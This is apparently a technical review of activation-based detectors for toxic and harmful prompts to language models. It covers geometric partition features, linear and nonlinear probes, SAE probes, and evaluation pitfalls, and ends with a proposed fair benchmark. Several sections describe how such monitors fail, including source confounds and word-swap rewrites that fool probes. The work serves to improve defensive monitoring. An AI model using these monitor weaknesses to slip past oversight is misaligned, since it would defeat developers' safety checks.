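Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how the source of prompts affects a related task, the detection of malicious prompts such as attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The benchmark combined 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely benign. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached a ROC-AUC of 99.6% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, the ROC-AUC fell to 91.2%. A separate classifier identified a prompt's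 dataset from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy.

Including harmless and harmful texts from every source reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In one of Fomin's datasets, half the prompts were malicious and half benign, yet accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the training data excluded that dataset. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving some samples more weight and removing the directions that best identify a dataset, but none closed the gap.

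Balestriero and colleagues don't report a test on a held-out source. One could train a detector on toxic and clean Wikipedia comments, test it on Pile documents with and without insertions, and then swap the training and test sources. If the features capture toxicity in general, the detector should do well on both tests.

Geometric statistics have also been seen to shift with a text's subject in other tasks. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) examines statistics meant to detect false or irrelevant answers from a model's internal vectors. A simple normalization for differences between domains raised the ROC-AUC across domains by 34 points. The seven features might benefit from a similar correction, such as subtracting each source's average, but this requires both toxic and harmless texts from every source. If all Wikipedia comments are toxic, subtracting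 their average also removes the shared effect of toxicity.

### Adding the clean Wikipedia comments

Clean Wikipedia comments are a natural check, since they come from the same source as the toxic ones, but Balestriero and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they used them. In the main text, they list clean comments among the harmless texts in Omni-Toxic. In the caption of an appendix table, they write that the main comparison omitted these comments and that the table includes them.

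The numbers support the caption. With Llama-2-7B and a linear classifier, the ROC-AUC is 99.18% in the main comparison and 89.80% in the appendix table. Two experiments with the same features and the same harmless texts should not differ by more than nine points. The other appendix results are similar, at 89.15% for a random forest with Llama-2-7B, and 88.14% and 87.76% for the two classifiers with Mistral-7B.

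Adding clean comments raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs about twelvefold, from 0.82% to 10.2%. The simplest explanation is that a detector can no longer do well by treating every Wikipedia comment as toxic. It now has to separate hostile comments from ordinary ones written on the same site, often in the same style.

Balestriero and colleagues offer a different explanation. When they plotted the features in two dimensions, toxic and harmless texts overlapped much more once they included clean comments, which they attribute to many wrong labels in Jigsaw. To find such labels, they looked at comments that their classifier flagged but the raters had marked as clean. Three of the five examples they print contain obvious obscenities or slurs. Raters could reasonably disagree about the other two, a taunt about a sports result and a question to another editor, "What is wrong with you?"

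Wrong labels probably account for part of the drop, but they would have to be very common to account for all of it. Suppose about 201,000 comments labelled clean, the number in the source experiment, were added to the 35,000 other harmless texts, and that mislabelled toxic comments get the same scores as correctly labelled ones. About 45,000 of the comments labelled clean, or 22%, would have to be toxic to lower the ROC-AUC from 99.18% to 89.80%. Five examples can't establish an error rate that high.

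### Toxic sentences in ordinary documents

The Pile documents avoid the problem of source because each one appears with and without a toxic sentence. But that sentence is inserted at a random position, which may fall in the middle of another sentence or a line of code, and it rarely fits the subject. The detector may have learned to recognize this interruption rather than toxicity.

The inserted sentences come from ToxiGen, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups that Hartvigsen and colleagues generated with GPT-3. About half are toxic and the rest are harmless. The statements average 90 characters, and 98.2% contain no slurs or profanity, so a detector can't find most of the toxic ones by looking for offensive words. It could still flag a patent or code file that suddenly mentions a minority group, whether or not the mention is hostile.

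A controlled experiment could separate these possibilities by creating four versions of each document. The table shows the expected scores for a detector that responds to only one property.

| Inserted sentence | Detects toxicity | Detects insertions | Detects mentions of minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low | Low |
| Ordinary sentence from another document | Low | High | Low |
| Harmless ToxiGen sentence | Low | High | High |
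| Toxic ToxiGen sentence | High | High | High |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. If the existing detector gives harmless and toxic ToxiGen sentences similar scores, its success on the Pile documents depends little on toxicity. Researchers could then retrain it with the harmless insertions in the non-toxic class. A high ROC-AUC after retraining would show that the features can be used to detect toxicity, even though the original detector relied on an easier cue.

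Balestriero and colleagues report no control with harmless insertions. ToxiGen contains the sentences needed for one, with over 10,000 harmless statements about each group. The harmless and toxic sentences should be inserted at the same position. They should also have similar lengths, because toxic statements about women, for instance, average 81 characters and harmless ones 64. All versions of a document should go in the same set, either training or test.

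Some evidence suggests that geometric summaries react to disrupted text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated a text's token vectors in each layer as a cloud of points and estimated how many dimensions the cloud occupies. The peak dimension rose when they shuffled the tokens, and it tended to be higher for texts that were harder for the model to predict. These results make it plausible that insertions affect the seven features, but they don't demonstrate it, because shuffling disrupts a text much more than insertions do and the seven features don't measure this dimension.

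Truncation may also have made some labels wrong. The detectors process only the first 1,024 tokens of a text, and Viswanathan and colleagues found that 2,244 of 10,000 Pile documents were at least that long. In a document of 4,096 tokens, three quarters of the positions are past this limit. If the researchers inserted the sentences before truncating the documents, some toxic sentences were cut off, and the detector received two identical texts, one labelled toxic and the other harmless. Inserting the sentences after truncation would avoid this.

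### Near-perfect scores on Jigsaw

The original Jigsaw competition uses only Wikipedia comments, so neither source nor insertions can explain a high score. Competitors predicted six labels for each comment and were scored on the average ROC-AUC across the labels. Balestriero and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and reached 99.88% with Llama-2-7B and 99.86% with Llama-2-70B. The best score on the competition's leaderboard was 98.85%.

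The leading teams had used much more complicated methods. The winners combined several word representations and neural networks, and created extra training data by translating comments into French, German and Spanish and back into English. But they worked before large language models became available, so it isn't surprising in itself that Llama features could do better.

Surprisingly few errors remain. The table gives the ROC-AUC for Llama-2-7B in the official test and in another experiment, in which the researchers trained a linear classifier on 10% of the labels and tested it on comments set aside from the official training data.

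| Label | Boosted trees, official test set | Linear classifier with 10% of labels, different test set |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 99.99% | 87.32% |
| Severely toxic | 100.0% | 91.49% |
| Obscene | 99.99% | 89.38% |
| Threat | 99.31% | 75.81% |
| Insult | 99.99% | 88.95% |
| Identity hate | 100.0% | 84.85% |
| Average | 99.88% | 86.30% |

The two experiments differ in the number of labels, the classifier and the test set. More labels might not help much, since using all the labels instead of 10% raised the linear classifier's ROC-AUC only from 88.83% to 89.80% on Omni-Toxic with clean comments. A more flexible classifier might not help much either, because with all the labels the random forest did slightly worse than the linear classifier. Boosted trees could still behave differently on Jigsaw, but these results give no reason to expect a gain of over 13 points.

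The near-perfect scores also conflict with the claim that Jigsaw has many wrong labels. If a share m of the comments labelled clean are as toxic as those labelled toxic, a detector that judges only the text can reach a ROC-AUC of at most 1 − m/2. A score of 99.99% then allows only about one such error per 5,000 comments labelled clean. An error rate of 22%, which would explain the drop on Omni-Toxic, limits the ROC-AUC to 89%. The scores and the claim could both be correct only if the official test set had far more accurate labels than the comments in Omni-Toxic.

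The score for severe toxicity is especially hard to explain. Toxic and severely toxic comments differ only in degree, and human raters don't always draw the line in the same place. Yet the detector's ROC-AUC rounds to 100.0%, which means it reproduced their decisions almost perfectly from 224 numbers that don't record any words.

An evaluation error, such as including test comments in the training data, could produce scores like these, but there is no direct evidence of one. The paper includes code for calculating the features, but not for training or for splitting the data. Until someone reproduces the experiment, the official Jigsaw scores remain unexplained and are weak grounds for choosing these features over another detector.

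### Few labels and early layers

Even the lower results show that the features contain useful information. On Omni-Toxic with clean comments, a linear classifier came close to its best performance with only a small share of the labels. The table gives the ROC-AUC for Llama-2-7B.

| Training labels used | Linear classifier | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.82% | 71.50% |
| 10% | 88.83% | 76.40% |
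| 20% | 89.35% | 78.94% |
| All | 89.80% | 89.15% |

This suggests that a weighted sum of the features is enough to capture the relevant differences. It also favours the linear classifier for a new monitor, because labelled toxic prompts are often scarce. But the comparison uses a random mixture of known sources, so it doesn't show how many labels a detector would need for an unfamiliar kind of text.

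On Jigsaw alone, the number of labels mattered more. The average ROC-AUC for Llama-2-7B was 77.62% with 2% of the labels, 82.71% with 5% and 86.30% with 10%. Mistral-7B reached 74.04%, 81.37% and 86.09% with the same shares of labels, so the features were about equally useful in both models once there were enough labels. Threats were the hardest category. With 2% of the labels, their ROC-AUC was 65.53% for Llama and 54.99%, barely above chance, for Mistral.

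The early-layer results are attractive for monitoring because a system could reject a prompt before the model finishes processing it. But the same layers reveal a text's source almost perfectly, and Balestriero and colleagues report the three-layer toxicity result only for the main comparison, where a text's source helps predict whether it is toxic. A more convincing test would use the first three layers to separate toxic from clean Wikipedia comments.

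The features may also help people check labels. A reviewer could read the comments on which the classifier and the raters disagree most strongly and correct any wrong labels. This requires much less accuracy than automatic blocking, because a false alarm wastes only a little of the reviewer's time. Balestriero and colleagues recommend the features for coarse tasks, and checking labels fits that recommendation better than judging whether a single sentence in a long document is hostile.

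### Replications and later work

No independent replication of the toxicity results is known, and no later study is known to have used the seven features or Omni-Toxic.

In later work, two of the three original authors used another quantity from the same paper, an intrinsic dimension based on attention, which is higher when a token draws on more of the other tokens. Balestriero and colleagues had placed different sentences before an offensive statement. The model's responses were toxic when these sentences were about the same ethnic or religious group as the statement, but not when they were about something unrelated, such as the weather. In the examples printed for two such statements, the intrinsic dimension was between 68 and 100 for the non-toxic responses and between 123 and 152 for the toxic ones.

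These examples don't show that the higher dimension caused the toxic responses. The added sentences changed the topic and the dimension together, and more text about a group could by itself lead a model to produce similar text. A high dimension is also not specific to toxicity. *Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) later found that a large increase in the final layer went along with better answers, whereas an increase in the first layer did not.

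The most similar later detector, by Viswanathan and colleagues, also summarizes a prompt with a few numbers per layer and passes them to a linear classifier, but it uses the dimension of the token cloud instead of statistics of the partition. It separated malicious from benign prompts with 90% to 95% accuracy across datasets and outperformed two widely used safety classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty about the next token in each layer performed about equally well, so much of the geometric signal may reflect how predictable a prompt is.

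## Comparison with probes on internal activations

The seven features and a probe both use the same token vectors. The features are fixed in advance, while a probe learns from labelled examples which directions in the vectors matter. Anyone who can compute the features can also train a probe, so the features are worth using only if they detect something a probe misses or need fewer labels.

### From token vectors to a probe score

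A linear probe takes one activation vector z from one layer and computes a score s = w·z + b. Training, usually by logistic regression, sets the weights w and the bias b. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful. In the language model Gemma-3-27B, these vectors have 5,376 entries, so a linear probe on one layer has 5,377 parameters.

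A prompt has many tokens, so the probe also needs a pooling rule that leads from many vectors to one score. It can use only the last token, which draws on the whole prompt through attention, or average the vectors of all tokens (mean pooling). In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested two alternatives to mean pooling. Their suffix probe appends a question about whether the text contains harmful information and uses the vector of the final token. Their moving-average probe scores each token separately, s_t = σ(w·h_t), where h_t is the token's vector, and then smooths the scores and keeps the highest value:

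m_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·m_(t−1), score = max over t of m_t.

Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains 20 consecutive harmful tokens that score 0.9, and the rest score 0.1. The average score is 0.116, barely higher than a harmless prompt's. The moving average reaches 0.8 after three harmful tokens and approaches 0.9 by the end of the passage. A single stray token scoring 0.9 would raise it only to 0.5.

Some probes are nonlinear. An MLP probe (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network, w_out·ReLU(W_in z). Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, instead add powers of weighted sums to a linear probe:

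P_n(z) = b + w·z + Σ_(k=2..n) Σ_(r=1..R) λ_(k,r)·(u_(k,r)·z)^k.

The second-degree terms respond to pairs of entries in z, the third-degree terms to triples, and so on. Most of their experiments use a highest degree of 5 and an R of 64. They train one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so a monitor can stop after any degree. It can accept a confident linear score and compute the higher terms only for ambiguous prompts.

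Probes can also learn which tokens and layers to use. The probes in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) first combine the token vectors within each layer and then combine the layers. One version, "scoring attention", gives each vector a learned weight and takes the weighted average, which requires about 100,000 parameters. A larger version with 35 million parameters uses multi-head self-attention, the same kind of operation that the language model uses.

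### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc), x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The entries of f are called latents. Researchers hope that each latent responds to one recognizable concept, which individual entries of x rarely do.

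In the OpenAI study *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o activations, keeping 64 latents per token. For probing, they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold that leaves 64 latents active on average. They took the maximum of each latent over all tokens, selected the 1,000 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them.

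With a fixed threshold, each latent switches on at a hyperplane, so the latents also partition the space of activation vectors. In this partition, which latents are active matters far more than how many. The probe uses the identity and strength of the active latents, and an active fraction would discard both. Under the original TopK rule, that fraction would be 64 out of 512,000 for every token, so it would carry no information. Yet with enough training data, ten latents were sufficient for competitive detection of harassment.

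### Can partition features beat the activations?

Let H be the vectors of all tokens in all layers, and φ(H) the partition features. A classifier c that uses the features computes c(φ(H)), which is also a function of H. The best possible classifier of the activations is therefore at least as good as the best possible classifier of the features. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality,

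I(Y; φ(H)) ≤ I(Y; H),

where Y is the label and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't settle which detector to use. The model computes H from the prompt's text, so by the same argument no probe can beat the best possible classifier of the raw text. Developers still use activations because they can't find that ideal classifier, and the model's computations make the relevant information easier to extract. Partition features could help in the same way if they made some of that information easier to learn.

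The partition features are most likely to help when labels are scarce. A linear classifier with d inputs can fit any labelling of d + 1 points in general position, even a random one. A probe on one layer of Llama-2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, can therefore fit 4,097 prompts perfectly without learning anything useful. A linear classifier on the 224 partition features reaches this limit at 225 prompts. A penalty on large weights reduces the probe's disadvantage, and only an experiment can show how much remains.

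Features computed from individual tokens can also contain information that mean pooling discards. Suppose two prompts have two tokens each, and the average token vector is the same for both. In each prompt, the tokens lie on opposite sides of a boundary, at a distance of 0.1 in the first prompt and 2 in the second. A probe on the mean-pooled vector cannot distinguish the prompts, however complex it is, because its input is identical for both. The mean boundary distance does distinguish them, since it is 0.1 for the first prompt and 2 for the second.

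This advantage disappears if the probe processes tokens separately. A linear score still can't flag tokens close to a boundary on either side, but a second-degree polynomial can, because (w·x)² is small exactly when the token is close to the boundary. The features also combine all layers while most probes use one, but a probe can use all layers too.

Taking the minimum or maximum over tokens helps only if the underlying statistic separates individual tokens well. In the example with 20 harmful tokens out of 1,000, suppose the active fraction is normally distributed and averages one standard deviation higher for harmful tokens. The highest harmful token is then on average 2.9 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and the highest harmless token is 3.2 above it, so the maximum usually comes from a harmless token. If a trained score separated the two groups by four standard deviations,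 the highest harmful token would average 5.9 standard deviations above the harmless mean, well above the highest harmless token.

### How well probes detect harmful prompts

Cunningham's team trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written while attacking another safety system. For comparison, they also trained separate classifiers from smaller models in the same family as the monitored model. They scored each detector by the area under its ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, using a logarithmic scale for those rates, which gives low rates more weight.

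The performance of the moving-average and suffix probes fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues train the mean-pooled and moving-average probes in the same way, so the large gap between them comes from how they combine tokens at inference. The researchers did not test attacks designed to evade the probes.

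Nonlinear terms made less difference. Oldfield and colleagues used WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many written to disguise a harmful request. The table gives the F1 score in percent, which is the harmonic mean of recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The bilinear probe uses only products of pairs of entries.

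| Probe on mean-pooled activations | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial improved on the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points, although it has about 250 times as many parameters. Its advantage was larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, it was almost 10 points more accurate for requests involving private information or social stereotypes. These results provide little evidence about the nonlinearity in partition features, because those features count signs and measure distances for each token before any averaging.

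Meyoyan and Del Corro found much larger gains when probes learned which internal activations to use. They attached probes to Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on ToxicChat, about 10,000 prompts from real users. The table gives F1 for probes trained on ToxicChat and on WildGuardMix, and the total time per prompt. The language model alone takes 26.4 milliseconds.

| Probe | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix | Time per prompt |
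|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum pooling | 73.5% | 53.3% | 29.7 ms |
| Scoring attention | 80.5% | 64.8% | 30.9 ms |
| Multi-head self-attention | 84.5% | 72.9% | 40.3 ms |

The gap between the simplest and the most complex probe grew from 11 points to almost 20 when the training data came from a different source. In this comparison, fixed summaries transferred worse than learned ones. The seven partition features are also fixed summaries, but Meyoyan and Del Corro pooled raw activations, so their result applies to these features only by analogy.

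Neither approach adds much computing time, so speed is little reason to choose one over the other. For each token, the feedforward block of one Llama-2-7B layer performs about 135 million multiplications. A linear probe adds 4,096, and the partition features add a sign check and a division for each of 11,008 gate values. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's latency tests, running a separate 7-billion-parameter safety model before the language model raised total latency to 100.3 milliseconds.

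In the OpenAI study, Tillman and Mossing varied the number of labels used to train probes for harassment, violence, incorrect answers and the sentiment of film reviews. The harassment and violence examples came from 2,610 passages labelled by experts. With few labels, probes worked best when the researchers appended a question about the category and used the last token. Given more training data, SAE probes caught up, except on sentiment. But in two of four tests on a new language or conversation format, SAE probes generalized worse than ordinary last-token probes that performed equally well on familiar data.

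Taking the maximum over tokens improved probes on SAE latents but worsened probes on raw activations. Tillman and Mossing expected this, because the maximum of a coordinate is useful only if a high value has a consistent meaning. An active fraction has a consistent definition, but nobody has shown that a high fraction indicates anything about harm.

### Small geometric summaries that do work

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) comes closest to testing a handful of geometric features against probes on the same models and data. It computes three signed margins in each layer from the activation of a prompt's last token. The first is the difference between the activation's distances to the average safe and the average unsafe training prompt, the second compares its distances to the nearest prompts of each class, and the third is the score of a linear probe. Thirteen numbers summarize how each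 margin varies across layers, such as its lowest value and the share of layers on the unsafe side. A logistic regression uses the resulting 39 numbers.

The table gives averages over nine language models and seven safety datasets. For the last column, the researchers held out each dataset in turn for testing.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | TPR at 3% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | ROC-AUC, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
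| Linear probe, best layer | 94.1% | 56.4% | 68.6% | 84.2% |
| Linear probes on all layers, combined | 95.4% | 64.1% | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| 39 geometric summaries | 95.5% | 64.3% | 75.0% | 89.8% |

Compressing each prompt to 39 numbers thus worked as well as combining the probe scores directly. But those numbers summarize distances to boundaries and averages that Sim and Park fitted with safety labels. A language model's gate boundaries come from its general training, so they may not separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The result shows that a small set of geometric features can be enough, but not that partition features are.

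### Trends across tokens

The seven features also ignore token order. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied a different per-token statistic for which order matters. They converted each token's vector in an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities and computed their entropy, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. They compared simple summaries, such as the mean entropy over a prompt, with measures of whether entropy tends to rise or fall from one token to the next.

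One such measure is Kendall's τ, which is the share of all token pairs in which the later token has the higher value, minus the share in which it has the lower value. A second measure, monotonicity, is the share of consecutive steps that go in a direction fixed for each model. The table gives the ROC-AUC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary conversations.

| Summary of entropy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
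|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66.9% | 88.9% | 61.7% |
| Kendall's τ | 79.3% | 82.6% | 80.8% |
| Monotonicity | 97.1% | 93.9% | 74.1% |

The trends were more consistent across models, although the mean outperformed Kendall's τ on Qwen. The useful direction was downward for Llama and Qwen but upward for Gemma, so this detector needs some labelled examples to set its direction. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't compare the detector with trained probes or with one based on prompt length.

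A similar trend feature would be easy to add to the partition statistics. In the earlier three-token example, the active fractions are 2/3, 1 and 1/3 in the order A, B, C, which gives τ = −1/3. In the order C, A, B, the fractions rise at each step, so τ = 1. The results are for entropy, which is not a partition statistic, so they suggest only by analogy that adding this feature might be worthwhile.

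### Probes that learn surface patterns

Probes can reach near-perfect scores without detecting harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on last-token activations to separate a set of malicious prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but detected only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other malicious sets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

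These results use a fixed threshold and sets that contain only harmful prompts, so they don't directly show how much ROC-AUC fell. A shift in all scores could greatly reduce the detection rate without changing the ranking. But the ranking must also have worsened in at least one case. A classifier on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of harmless prompts from Dolly. Its true-positive rate is therefore zero up to an FPR of 10.2%, which limits the ROC-AUC for this pair of datasets to 89.8%.

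Wang's team then tested what the activation classifiers had learned. A simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences was more than 95% accurate on most pairs of familiar datasets. The team also had GPT-4o replace harmful words with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The activation classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences, the activation classifiers flagged at most 17%.

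Some replacements were odd because the instructions asked for words that sounded or looked similar, so the classifiers may have reacted partly to unnatural text. But the classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of naturally worded safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Oldfield's results cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion that such pattern learning is inherent to probing. A linear probe trained on the much larger and more varied WildGuardMix caught 99% of HarmBench prompts. It transferred less well to ToxicChat, where it caught 78.7% of toxic prompts but also flagged 12.5% of harmless ones, and only about a third of its alarms were correct. Oldfield's team attribute this mainly to different definitions of harm in the two datasets. Varied training data seems to prevent the worst failures, but each dataset's labelling rules still affect what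 a probe learns.

Coarse geometric features might avoid this problem, because a classifier with fewer inputs has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. One result from Sim and Park gives this idea indirect support. On the three hardest datasets, each held out in turn, summaries based only on distances to the class averages reached a ROC-AUC of 83.7%, compared with 82.5% for summaries of trained linear boundaries. At 5% FPR, they caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 33.8%. The support is indirect because a class average still uses every entry of the activation vector. The advantage came from a simpler way of fitting a direction, and partition features don't use such a direction.

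There are stronger reasons to expect partition features to do worse. Changing "bomb" to "bread" directly replaces only one token, so it barely changes an average over the whole prompt, whereas the sentence structure that misled the activation classifiers affects every token. The toxicity experiments also showed that the features identify a text's source almost perfectly, so they contain plenty of surface information that a classifier could use.

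Monotonicity, a statistic used without a trained classifier, also fails to separate harmful requests from harmless prompts that resemble them. When Nikolenko's team replaced the ordinary conversations with such prompts, monotonicity's average ROC-AUC fell from 94.1% to about 35% on both Llama and Qwen. The harmless prompts showed the trend that was supposed to indicate harm even more strongly than the harmful ones did.

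Using early layers may make the problem worse. Wang's classifiers were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar sources even in the first layer. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity probes on paired texts intended to separate toxic intent from keywords. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the average probe score for toxic texts rose most steeply at layer 22. This suggests that a detector limited to the first three layers, like the fastest spline detector, would respond more to vocabulary than to meaning, although nobody has tested this for partition features.

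### Rare toxic prompts and false alarms

In *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), Hu, Piet and colleagues trained a sparse logistic regression on the scores that Llama-2-7B assigns to every possible first token of its response. Words that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", receive higher scores after toxic prompts, even when the model goes on to answer. On ToxicChat, the detector caught 42.54% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.25% for Llama Guard.

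Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are toxic. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, the detector catches about 425 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so about 30% of its alarms are correct. At an FPR of 1%, it catches about 812 (81.22%) but raises 9,990 false alarms, so only 7.5% of its alarms are correct. Llama Guard catches about 53 toxic prompts at an FPR of 0.1%, with the same 999 false alarms.

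The estimate of 999 is uncertain. The test set contains 4,721 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 0.1% allows only four false alarms. On new prompts of the same kind, the rate could easily be half or double that.

ROC-AUC doesn't reveal these differences. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a standard normal distribution, and those of toxic prompts follow one with a higher mean. The table compares three detectors that all have a ROC-AUC of 98% but differ in how widely the toxic scores vary.

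| Standard deviation of toxic scores | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Toxic prompts caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1 | 42.6% | 426 | 999 | 30% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 774 | 999 | 44% |

Real detectors can also differ more in TPR at a low FPR than in ROC-AUC. Sim and Park's 39 summaries beat the best single-layer probe by only 1.4 points of ROC-AUC but by 7.9 points of TPR at 3% FPR. A change of dataset can also have its largest effect on TPR at a low FPR. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on either ToxicChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of user prompts, and tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Training on ToxicChat instead of LMSYS-Chat-1M lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for how rare toxic prompts are, from 98.2% to 95.9%, but it lowered TPR at 0.1% FPR from 66.9% to 31.3%.

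The right operating point depends on what happens after an alarm. Even an FPR of 0.1% may be too high if the monitor blocks prompts automatically, but a higher rate is acceptable if it passes suspicious prompts to a stronger classifier. At 10% FPR, Hu's detector catches 98.3% of toxic prompts, and the stronger classifier would examine only about a tenth of the traffic. Partition features might be good enough for this first stage even if they failed at 0.1% FPR.

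### A fair head-to-head test

Neither Balestriero and colleagues nor any of these probe studies compared partition features with a trained probe on the same model and data split. A fair test would compute every score from the same runs of one language model. It would use several sources of text, each with toxic and harmless examples matched in length and topic, and hold out one source at a time.

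The test should include the following detectors.

| Detector | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Prompt length and word counts | Measures how much of the task requires no language model |
| Linear probe on the best layer, with moving average | Provides a cheap, strong baseline |
| Linear probes on all layers, combined | Gives the probe access to as many layers as the features |
| Seven partition features per layer | Tests the proposed method |
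| Mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of a probe's token scores in each layer | Shows whether the summaries or the partition are responsible for a good result |
| Seven features from random hyperplanes | Shows whether the model's own boundaries matter |
| Best probe combined with partition features | Shows whether the features add anything to a probe |

All trained detectors should receive the same labelled prompts, in sets of, for instance, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The small sets matter because partition features are most likely to do well when labels are scarce. The researchers should choose layers, penalties and other settings using only the training sources. They should also test each detector on harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones, such as Wang's rewritten requests.

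The main measures should be TPR at 0.1% and 1% FPR. At 0.1% FPR, 100,000 harmless test prompts would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. The researchers should set each threshold on harmless prompts from the training sources and then report the actual FPR on the held-out source, since a developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the texts it will be used on.

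The last row of the table matters most for a developer who already has a probe. Partition features alone could be less accurate than the probe and still be useful if they caught toxic prompts that the probe missed. If the combined detector did no better than the probe on held-out sources, even with only 100 labels, there would be little reason to compute the features for this purpose.
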